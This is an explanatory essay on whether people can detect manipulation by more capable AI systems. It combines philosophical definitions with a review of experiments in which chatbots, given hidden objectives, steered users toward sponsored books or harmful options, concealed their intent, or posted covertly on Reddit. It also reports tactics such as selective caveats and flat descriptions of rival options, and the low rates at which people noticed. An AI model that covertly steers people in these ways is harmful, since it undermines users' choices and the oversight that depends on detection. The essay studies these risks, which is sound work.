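# Can people detect manipulation by a more capable AI?

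## What is manipulation, and what would it mean to detect it?

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, observed that people who would never assault or steal from anyone often manipulate their friends and loved ones. Conversational AI systems can also manipulate people, and detecting AI manipulation means recognizing when they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists possible harms that include people being talked into damaging decisions and, in scenarios where humans lose control of AI, systems using manipulation to escape oversight. Detection is hardest when the AI is more capable than the person and the person does not understand what it is trying to achieve. Most experiments so far use present-day systems with objectives that researchers gave them, so it is debatable how far their results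 apply to the hardest case.

Suppose a nurse, Nora, asks an AI adviser which of two job offers to accept. One is from the hospital in her own town, and the other is from a chain of private clinics two hundred miles away that pays more. The adviser has a hidden objective, which is an aim it pursues in the conversation without telling her. In this case, it wants her to choose the clinics. The reason might be simple, such as a referral fee for the company that runs the adviser, or it might be part of a longer plan that Nora could not follow even if someone explained it to her. The capability gap is the difference between what the adviser and Nora can each work out, foresee and check about this decision.

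### Persuasion, deception, manipulation, coercion

Persuasion is any attempt to change someone's beliefs or actions through communication. Rational persuasion does this by offering reasons that the person can examine. For example, the adviser uses rational persuasion if it tells Nora that the clinics pay 9,000 more a year, shows her the line in the contract and adds that the night shifts are longer.

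Deception begins when the adviser tells her, without any grounds, that the hospital is about to close her ward. To deceive someone is to cause them to believe something false, either on purpose or, for a system without clear intentions, as a means that its training rewarded. True statements can also deceive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real, recent plane crashes.

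Manipulation is broader than deception. The adviser could work on Nora's feelings without giving her any false beliefs, for example by remarking, whenever she leans toward the hospital, that a nurse who took her career seriously would have decided by now. Recognisable tactics of this sort, such as flattery, false urgency or an appeal to guilt, are called manipulative cues. Carroll and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation, as does a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

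Coercion is a separate category. Following the philosopher Allen Wood, Carroll and colleagues describe it as cutting a person's acceptable options down to one. Suppose the adviser can read Nora's email and threatens to publish her medical history unless she signs with the clinics. Her reasoning still works, and she signs because that is now the sensible thing to do.

Steering is moving a person toward an objective by any means, manipulative or not. The term is useful because the borders between these categories are disputed. The adviser is steering Nora in every version above.

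### Rival accounts and their hard cases

What makes steering manipulative? Philosophers have given several answers, and each sends an observer looking for something different.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. The target is not conscious of the influence and "couldn't easily become aware of" it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes them. This definition fits the case of Nora, who takes the adviser for a neutral helper, but it doesn't fit guilt trips. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. The tactic is obvious, but she feels terrible and cancels the trip.

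Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. When a person sees the influence, as in such cases, they call it persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and coercion if she does not. The daughter's case fits neither category well. "Coercion" seems wrong because she could still have gone to New York, so her father did not reduce her options to one, and "persuasion" is a strange name for wearing somebody down with guilt.

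Another question is what must stay hidden for influence to count as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and how the message was produced as candidates. If hiding how the message was produced were enough, every unlabelled piece of AI text would be manipulative. Nora knows that the adviser is influencing her, since she asked it to, but she doesn't know its purpose. Some philosophers think this intention is what must be hidden, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models change people's beliefs, similarly refers to "covert optimization for an undisclosed objective". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the view that manipulation must hide something, a teenager who nags for a new phone and does so openly.

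Robert Noggle's 1996 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. The guilt trip now counts as manipulation if the guilt is excessive. So does an adviser's attempt to keep Nora's attention on a colleague's burnout when the staffing figures should decide the matter.

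Pressure is hard for this account to explain, because someone who gives in to nagging may have no false belief and no misplaced emotion. Noggle answers in a later version (2025) that such people also make a mistake, because they act against their own better judgement, but it is not obvious that everyone who yields to pressure does so. A second difficulty is whose standard decides that a mental state is faulty. If it is the manipulator's, an observer has to know what the adviser believes. If it is an objective standard, somebody has to know how worried about the hospital Nora ought to be, which is roughly what she was asking the adviser.

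Klenk instead looks at why the manipulator chose a method. On this account, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons for it to that person. The test is whether the manipulator would have used the same method if it had revealed no reasons. Suppose the adviser tells Nora about the higher pay because that message gets nurses to sign, and would have used a sob story if that had worked better. Then it manipulates her, even though the pay figure is correct and relevant. If another adviser sent her the same sentence to inform her, that would not be manipulation.

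The problem with this account is its breadth. Most selling is indifferent to the buyer's reasons, and parents of small children often use whatever works, so much of both would count as manipulation. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. That reply is consistent, but it means that a further theory is needed to identify the worrying cases.

Carroll and colleagues do not offer a definition. They set out four axes along which definitions vary:

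- **Incentive.** The system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. They borrow causal influence diagrams, which map how a system's actions lead to its reward; an incentive shows up as a path from action to reward that runs through the person.
- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve an objective. They stress that this says nothing about whether it has a mind.
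- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm.** On the version they discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it.

Nora's adviser scores on the incentive axis if its training rewarded sign-ups at the clinics. One could test its intent by changing the conversation. If Nora says money does not matter to her, and the adviser switches to career prospects and then to the climate, but steers her to the clinics every time, its behaviour looks like planning. But none of the axes is easy to use as a requirement. A system may never act on an incentive it has, and a system trying random actions in training may do something covert and harmful by accident.

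Their hard case is a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more. It has an incentive to change what pupils believe, does so systematically, and would be useless if it didn't. Nobody would object to it, because it does no harm, but harm is the axis that depends most on contested values.

### A stricter standard for machines

People tolerate a good deal of mild deception. A lawyer professes confidence in a client's innocence, and a carmaker advertises its safety award without mentioning the better award a competitor won. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that this does limited damage among humans for two reasons. People expect it and use their intuitive grasp of human psychology to correct for it, and they are roughly equal in intellect and eloquence, so nobody can take too much advantage by subtle means alone. Neither safeguard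 is secure with AI, because people have no comparable feel for how these systems work, and a more capable AI is by definition not their rough equal. Such a system might do serious harm while staying within the ordinary human rules of honesty.

Tarsney therefore defines deception and manipulation by their effects on the listener, without reference to intent or concealment. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has been given all the available relevant information and adequate time to think. It is manipulative if it tends to move her choice further from the one she would endorse in those conditions. Suppose Nora is 60 per cent confident that the hospital job is secure, and would be 70 per cent confident in semi-ideal conditions. An adviser that lowers her confidence to 50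 per cent misleads her, and so does one that raises it to 90, because either change leaves her 20 points away from 70 instead of 10.

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that purely behavioural definitions like this one miss what is distinctive about strategic deception and include simpler, less dangerous forms. By such a definition, an adviser that repeats an out-of-date web page about the hospital's finances deceives Nora just as one plotting against her would. Tarsney's standard also excludes some cases that many people would call manipulation, such as the adviser frightening Nora into a job that she would have endorsed on reflection anyway. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the term "process harm" for what the standard leaves out, the harm that lies in how an influence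 works.

A large capability gap adds another difficulty. Tarsney makes the conditions only semi-ideal so that nobody has to decide for Nora what she ought rationally to believe. But this leaves her with only public information and her own reasoning. If the adviser can work out things that no public record contains, or can predict what she will conclude from the full file, she might still endorse the belief it planted.

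### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

Philosophers disagree about how much intent manipulation requires, even between people. Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need only aim to get their way and be reckless about the means, and that they may not be aware of their aim. Noggle's view is more demanding. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes it as the view that manipulators intentionally influence others' attitudes.

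Software makes it pressing to decide whether manipulation requires intent. Klenk describes automated tools that test several versions of a web page on visitors and then install whichever sells best. The winning design may well trick people, though nobody chose it for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can drop the intent requirement or keep it and deny that such systems manipulate, but many readers will probably dislike both. Other options are to say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or to define manipulation as a lack of concern for how an influence works, which a machine can display without having a mind. Designers who did not take enough care might also be to blame. For legal purposes, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the designer's aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or foreseeable effects.

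Researchers who have to score real conversations tend to leave intent out of their definitions for a practical reason. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, treats deception as material misrepresentation, judged against a fixed set of facts, because "intent is not identified from the transcript". A survey, *AI Deception* (2025), borrows from the study of animal signals and defines deception as inducing false beliefs that benefit the deceiver.

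It seems right to leave intent out when classifying what happened to Nora, because a false belief about her ward does her the same harm wherever it came from. But intent, or something that functions like it, matters a great deal for predicting what the adviser will do next. An adviser that was merely wrong about the ward should stop repeating the claim once someone corrects it, while one that is pursuing an objective will look for another way to achieve it. Tarsney concedes that a system which intends to deceive may mislead people in a wider range of circumstances. Berger's definition requires the system's behaviour to result from both an internal state that works like a belief that the claim is false and another that works like a desire for the person to accept it. This definition better describes what people fear from more capable systems with goals of their own, but whether it applies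 depends on internal states that Nora cannot see.

### How the definition settles part of the answer

Klenk points out an odd consequence of the hidden-influence account. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride, the salesman has not manipulated him. On this account, people by definition cannot detect manipulation unaided while it is happening. They can only find out afterwards or from somebody else. One can weaken the definition to require only attempted concealment, so that the salesman's failed ploy still counts, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reserve the word "manipulation" for attempts that succeed.

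If manipulation need not be hidden, people can detect it as it happens, but detecting it may not help them. Klenk imagines a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. She was not manipulated according to the hidden-influence account, but the other accounts allow that she may have been, even though she was fully aware of it. A study's count of how many people "detected manipulation" therefore means little unless readers know which definition the study used.

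### Four things to detect

"Detecting manipulation" also runs together several different achievements.

Nora might detect that influence occurred. She leaned toward the hospital before the conversation and toward the clinics after it. This change in her stated belief is a belief shift, and she can notice one without being able to explain it. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system changed them in a particular way can prompt them to say yes, so her answer would be an imperfect measure of the shift.

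She might detect which statements influenced her. To do that, she would have to recognize that the remark about ambitious nurses swayed her and the salary figure did not, which takes more than an uneasy feeling.

She might detect that the influence was illegitimate. She could still be unsure of this even if she had the whole transcript with the correct passage underlined. Klenk gives the example "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation.

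She might also detect the purpose of the manipulation. Knowing it could change how she interprets everything else. For example, an emphasis on salary looks different once she knows about the referral fee. Whether anyone can infer an AI's goals from its conversation is a large question in itself.

Either of these can happen without the other. Nora could correctly suspect the clinics of paying the adviser but be unable to point to one improper sentence. She could also object to clumsy flattery but overlook the careful choice of facts that led to her decision.

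### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Measuring how well a person detects manipulation takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of manipulated cases she flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases she flags. The hit rate alone is not enough, because a person who calls every conversation manipulative will catch every case without distinguishing manipulated conversations from innocent ones.

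How often a flag is right also depends on the base rate, which is how common manipulation is. Suppose the adviser holds 1,000 conversations and manipulates in 20 of them, a base rate of 2 per cent. A careful reader with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent flags 16 of the 20 manipulated conversations and 98 of the 980 innocent ones. Of her 114 flags, 16 are right, or about one in seven. If the adviser manipulated in half of the conversations, the same reader, with the same hit and false alarm rates, would flag 400 correctly and 50 wrongly, and about nine in ten of her flags would be right.

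The example also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. At the 2 per cent base rate, a reader who never flags anything is right 98 per cent of the time. Researchers set the base rate in an experiment, but nobody knows it for a capable system with goals of its own. Such a system might manipulate people only in the few conversations that matter most to its goals.

### The behaviour test and the outcome test

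People can look for evidence of manipulation in the AI's behaviour or in its effects. A behaviour test examines what the AI says and how it says it. Nora, or someone else reading the conversation, checks it for manipulative cues, false claims and suspicious omissions. An outcome test examines the effects on beliefs, choices or the wider world, for example by comparing what Nora believed or chose afterwards with what she should have believed or chosen.

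Klenk doubts that the wording of a message can show whether it is manipulative, since there is probably no inherent connection between the words and their manipulativeness. If the indifference account is right, this follows, because the two advisers who send Nora the same sentence about pay differ only in why they sent it. A behaviour test could still work in practice if manipulators tend to leave cues. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer for today's systems may not hold for a system capable enough to manipulate without leaving cues.

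The outcome test avoids the problem of wording, but it needs a counterfactual baseline, meaning what the person would have believed or done without the influence. Nora's view before the conversation is a poor baseline because, as Carroll and colleagues note, people change without anyone manipulating them. Many changes are also for the better, and Nora consulted the adviser because she hoped to learn something. Tarsney describes a fuller comparison between people's beliefs or choices before exposure to the AI, those afterward, and those they endorse in the closest approximation to semi-ideal conditions that researchers can arrange. Tarsney also calls it "not remotely realistic to do at scale", because evaluating even one model would take thousands of hours of human work. Researchers can at least compare people who had the adviser with people who did not, but Nora makes her choice once and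 has no such group to compare herself with.

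## Do people notice when they are being deceived or steered?

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged statements in real time, without special aids or training. On average, they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and mistook 39 per cent of the truths for lies. If Nora is an average judge, her feeling that the adviser is lying is very weak evidence, because she would have the same feeling about roughly two in five of its true statements.

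When Bond and DePaulo looked at individual judges, they found no sign of gifted lie-catchers hidden by the average. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual scored about 75 per cent, no higher than the best score luck would produce among so many guessers. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers whether people look for the wrong signs or liars give off too few signs to find. People do have firm ideas about how liars come across. Across 153 samples, judgements of deception correlated with impressions of incompetence at 0.59. But there is also little to find, since most of the 158 behavioural cues that researchers have examined had no relation to lying, and the rest had only a weak one. Teaching people better cues can't help much if the cues are so weak. A text chatbot gives off even fewer of these cues because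 it has no face or voice, though its wording might contain cues that human liars don't leave.

### Trust by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine developed truth-default theory partly to explain why accuracy in these experiments is only slightly better than chance. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for IAI, Levine argues that people are usually honest unless they have a specific reason to deceive, and that listeners believe them without considering whether they are honest unless a possible motive or something else triggers suspicion.

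Trusting by default is reasonable when most statements are true, and it fits the finding that people who beat chance generally do so by recognising truths, not lies (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016). But laboratory studies ask participants outright whether they have just heard a lie, which itself prompts suspicion. The figure of 54 per cent may therefore overstate the accuracy of someone like Nora, who is simply taking advice and is not asked that question.

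Suspicion alone doesn't solve the problem. Levine and colleagues found that suspicious judges catch more lies but also doubt more truths, and that these effects roughly cancel out. Indirect measures led ten Brinke and colleagues to suggest that people may detect deception without being aware of it. Even if they do, Nora has to choose a job based on what she is aware of.

In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and describe how they found out. Most had relied on a third person, physical evidence, a conflict between the story and what they already knew, or the liar's confession, rather than on the liar's behaviour. Ten Brinke and colleagues also observe that catching a lie often takes time and outside information. They add that an early accusation can harm the accuser if it is wrong, so even someone with a correct hunch has a reason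 to keep quiet.

Students can only recall lies they eventually caught, so the study cannot show how many they never discovered. It does suggest that Nora would need something outside the conversation to contradict the adviser. She might learn that her ward is not closing by phoning a colleague, or by walking past it a year later. A more capable adviser could choose claims that nobody Nora knows can check. If an adviser steered her without saying anything false, there would be no lie for outside evidence to contradict.

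### How well do people know what influenced them?

Nora can notice steering that involves no lies only if she knows what influenced her, and people are often wrong about that. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their choices often offer a plausible theory about why someone would choose that way, and mistake it for a memory of what happened in their heads.

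In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of these swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this failure "choice blindness".

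People may monitor themselves better when they choose a job than when they judge identical stockings or a stranger's photograph, because they care more about the result. Critics of Nisbett and Wilson also pointed out that the effect of position showed up only in the totals across many shoppers, so no single shopper could have observed it. But the same is true of Nora, who makes only one choice. If the adviser's remark about ambitious nurses made her 15 per cent more likely to choose the clinics, nothing in her own experience would show it. She would probably say, perhaps correctly, that she chose them for the money.

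### An AI that sells books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice when a current model steers them. The researchers asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose a book, which they expected to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. A fifth of the books were designated as sponsored at random. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others, and people who chose without any influence would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

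Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model). One version of the chatbot also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The researchers instructed another version to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. They then tested two variations of the persuasive chatbot, one with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels, and one told to hide what it was doing.

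Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering, and asked those who said yes to name the products the system had favoured. "Identification accuracy" in the table is the share of the named products that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Identification accuracy |
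|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books, and more than three-quarters of the people who talked to it did not notice they were being steered. People who used the neutral chatbot chose sponsored books little more often than those who used the search page, so the conversational format did not explain the increase. Salvi and colleagues also found no significant differences between the five models, so no single model was responsible.

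People who became suspicious were usually right about which products were sponsored. In the ordinary persuasion version, 80.1 per cent of the products they named were sponsored. The evidence was available, but most people did not think to look for it, as truth-default theory would predict.

Some of the signs that readers missed were visible on the screen. The persuasive chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others in the same conversation. They also praised the sponsored books lavishly, but the tactics most strongly correlated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. This doesn't show that the tactics caused the choices, because the models chose their own tactics in response to each reader. Such tactics would still be easy to miss, since a reader told that a thriller "may feel slow" has no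 reason to think the remark is meant to promote another book.

Participants also did not feel afterwards that something had gone wrong. In every version of the study, they were about equally confident that the book suited them. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book at about the same rate as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in each version with a persuasive chatbot.

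The readers' satisfaction with their books is weak evidence that they would have made the same choice with better information, because most of them had never heard the competing books described fairly. The stakes were also low, since a free e-book gives people little reason to be vigilant. Someone choosing a job might examine the advice more closely, though an adviser with more to gain might also put more effort into steering them.

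### The price of hiding

When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the persuasion became harder to notice but also weaker. The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 40.7 per cent, still well above the 26.8 per cent for the neutral chatbot.

With the neutral chatbot's figures subtracted, the effect on choices fell from 34 percentage points to 14, or by about three-fifths. The extra share of people who noticed bias fell from 12 points to 4, or by about two-thirds. Since these declines are nearly proportional, people seem to have noticed less mainly because the models influenced their choices less.

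The conversations support this reading. The concealing models were less likely to reserve personal appeals for the sponsored books, and they mostly stopped giving the other books perfunctory descriptions. These changes, together with differences in wording, statistically account for over 90 per cent of the gap in choices between open and concealed persuasion.

The shopping experiment does not show that these models can hide their influence without weakening it. However, they received only a short instruction and had no chance to practise. A system that had learned over many conversations which kinds of influence people overlook might lose less of its effect when hiding its influence, and the data don't rule that out.

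### What is a suspicion worth?

In the persuasion version, 22.3 per cent of people noticed bias, which is the hit rate. The closest thing to a false alarm rate is the 10.7 per cent who reported bias after talking to the neutral chatbot. People were therefore about twice as likely to report bias in the persuasion version as with the neutral chatbot. With concealed persuasion, the hit rate was 14.6 per cent, and the difference from the neutral chatbot was too small to distinguish from chance.

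Suppose that 10,000 people each have one conversation with a chatbot, and that one conversation in a hundred is manipulative. Of the 100 people who meet a manipulative chatbot, about 22 (22.3 per cent) notice. Of the other 9,900, about 1,059 wrongly report bias, so about one suspicion in 48 is correct. If the manipulative chatbots conceal what they are doing, about 15 people notice, and about one suspicion in 74 is correct. Nora's suspicion would therefore raise the chance that her adviser is manipulating her from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent if manipulative chatbots don't conceal what they are doing, and to about 1.4 per cent if they do.

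However, the neutral chatbot is an imperfect control because it listed sponsored books first, so some of the people who reported bias were right. Of the products they named, 37.6 per cent were sponsored, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The false alarm rate in a wholly innocent conversation might be lower. If it were 2 per cent, about one suspicion in ten would be correct, which would make suspicion a far more useful signal. But 78 out of 100 people who talk to a manipulative chatbot would still never suspect it.

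The hit rate is uncertain too. Even when the researchers warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, only 39.9 per cent said they had noticed any bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the others may have noticed the labels but not taken them into account when judging the chatbot. If so, the question "Did you notice any bias?" misses some people who knew the chatbot was promoting certain books. Asking the question also invites suspicion, so the figure may include people who suspected nothing until they were asked.

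### Suspicions that nobody prompted

An earlier experiment partly avoids both problems. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI agent running on GPT-4o. Half considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication, and half considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the agent for at least ten turns.

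The researchers told one version of the agent to help the user impartially. They gave a second version a hidden objective, worth 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and zero for the good one. A third version had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt trips and false urgency. All three versions had the user's personality scores.

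In the purchase scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases when the agent had the hidden objective, 59.6 per cent when it also had the list of tactics, and 28.3 per cent when it was neutral. (These figures come from the paper's detailed results; its abstract gives 62.3 per cent for the hidden objective and 35.8 per cent for the neutral agent.) In the emotional scenarios, the corresponding rates were 42.3, 41.5 and 12.8 per cent. Giving GPT-4o the list of tactics as well as the goal evidently made little difference to people's final choices. The neutral agent's rates show how often people moved to a worse option without being steered.

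In the purchase scenarios, 86.8 per cent of participants still found the manipulative agent helpful when it had only the hidden objective, and 78.9 per cent did when it also had the tactics. Sabour and colleagues asked participants for their general impressions and counted those who mentioned an ulterior motive unprompted. In the purchase scenarios, nobody mentioned one after talking to the neutral agent, compared with 13.2 per cent for the agent with the hidden objective and 28.9 per cent for the agent that also had the tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the corresponding rates were 2.6, 8.1 and 9.8 per cent, and the differences were not statistically significant.

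These percentages represent very few people. Across both kinds of scenario, 23 of the 154 participants who had a manipulative agent mentioned signs of influence, as did one of the 79 who had a neutral agent. The hit rate was therefore about 15 per cent and the false alarm rate about 1 per cent. If one conversation in a hundred were manipulative, about one suspicion in nine would be correct, which is much better than the shopping experiment suggests. But one more false alarm would cut this to about one in 18. The safest conclusion is that people seldom become suspicious spontaneously, but their suspicion may be worth taking seriously when they do.

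People may also have been more suspicious of the agent with the list of tactics, perhaps because textbook tactics are easier to spot, but the numbers are again too small to be sure. If the pattern is real, the agent with the list was detected more often and gained almost nothing from using the tactics.

### Influence that doesn't feel like persuasion

In the experiments described so far, people knew they were receiving advice. A writing assistant can influence users less visibly, by suggesting the next few words of their own sentences. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, with an assistant that favoured one side. Both the texts and the writers' opinions moved toward that side. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants did not notice the assistant's bias. Mor Naaman, one of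 the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", because people think they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

The model behind that experiment is long out of date, but later work supports the finding. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. As before, participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, and a majority were unaware of its bias. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, larger than the shift from reading a fixed list of arguments. It also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

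That last result casts doubt on whether people can protect themselves by being selective about which suggestions they accept. A writer who rejects every suggestion has still read and considered each one, yet she could reasonably believe that the assistant has not influenced her and cite her text as evidence.

An AI can pass on a bias without offering any argument. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer on about 33 per cent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and on almost none where it agreed. Working with the AI also made participants' own judgements more biased, which is much harder for people to notice in themselves than a changed answer.

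### Seeing the product and missing the advertisement

Advertising in chatbots shows that people can notice the content of an influence without noticing its purpose. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked products into its answers. It chose products that matched the topic and a profile of the user that it assembled from the conversation. The researchers told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some participants saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw advertisements in answers with a "Sponsored" link in the corner.

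In the versions with advertising, between 67 and 88 per cent of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertisements. One participant couldn't tell "because I felt like it was just giving suggestions". Another noticed that the chatbot put Marvel into a story but thought it was relevant. Even among those who had the "Sponsored" link, 49 per cent noticed no advertisements, and only a handful of participants ever clicked on it. Many participants missed the advertising even though the chatbot promoted something whenever it was remotely relevant, nearly eight times per conversation on average. A commercial service that advertised less often might be harder to catch.

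Participants rated answers from the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers from the version without advertisements. Tang and Shin (2026), describing their own research in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, conclude that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising.

Some participants noticed the hidden advertising at once. One said that it was "fairly obvious because most LLMs do not do that". Comparing a chatbot with others in this way works only while most of them carry no hidden advertising, and the comparison is getting harder to make. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) lists Perplexity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon among the companies that have put advertisements into their AI products. It also describes widespread speculation among ChatGPT users that its answers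 contain paid placements. Some of these users may be right, but a user who sees only the answer cannot tell a paid recommendation from an ordinary one, so nobody can measure how often such suspicions are correct.

### The accounts on r/ChangeMyView

In a field experiment from late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-controlled accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted well over a thousand comments without disclosing that an AI had written them, and some claimed false identities, such as trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments were several times more persuasive than those of ordinary users, and that users never raised concerns that AI might have written them.

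This striking result is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody asked the users whether they were suspicious, and the forum's rules discourage them from accusing one another of arguing in bad faith. Some may have had doubts and not voiced them. The users were also deceived only about who was speaking to them, not about the commenters' aim, since everybody on the forum knows that people comment there to change others' minds.

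The forum's moderators learned of the experiment because the researchers told them after the last comments had gone up, and the moderators informed the users in April 2025. Confession was one of the ordinary ways that students in Park and Levine's study had found out about lies. An AI pursuing its own goals would have no ethics board asking it to disclose what it had done.

### Motives that people could have guessed

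In all of these experiments, researchers gave the AI a familiar aim: to sell a book, promote a brand, win an argument or favour one side of a public issue. Most participants did not ask what that aim might be, though they could have worked it out within a few guesses. Since people overlooked aims they already understood, they would probably not do much better with unfamiliar ones.

People may notice manipulation more easily when the motive is familiar. In Sabour and colleagues' study, 21 per cent of those who discussed purchases with a manipulative agent mentioned signs of influence, compared with 9 per cent of those who discussed emotional problems. People know why someone might want to sell them a fitness tracker, but it is less clear what an AI would gain by encouraging a person to blame herself for a quarrel. Without an apparent motive, they may have no reason to be suspicious. Other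 explanations are possible, since participants in the purchase scenarios could check the agent's claims against prices and reviews.

An unfamiliar aim might also make an AI easier to catch. If a system pursued a goal that no company or person would have, its advice might strike people as odd. The participant who saw through the advertising chatbot did so because it behaved unusually. But this would help only if the system's aim required it to say something unusual. Nora's adviser only has to recommend one of two respectable jobs, as people do every day.

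## Can manipulation be recognised from what the AI says?

Most participants in these experiments judged the AI by their general impression of it. Researchers who build behaviour tests instead use a checklist of manipulative cues. They define each cue with examples and have people or software mark the messages that contain it. Nora could go through her adviser's messages in the same way, but this would help her only if manipulative advisers' messages contain cues that honest advisers' messages don't.

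### Lists of cues

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) borrowed the term "dark patterns" from web design, where it refers to tricks such as hiding the button that cancels a subscription. They listed six for chatbots: favouring the developer's own brand, feigning friendship with the user, dishonestly reinforcing the user's opinions, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. They put 660 prompts to 14 models and had three language models mark the answers. On average, 48 per cent of the answers showed the pattern the prompt was meant to bring out. The rate ranged from 13 per cent for dishonest agreement to 79 per cent for sneaking.

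These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke the patterns, and the models are now old. The list also includes behaviour that isn't manipulation. For example, a chatbot that writes misinformation on request may harm the public, but it hasn't manipulated the person who asked for it.

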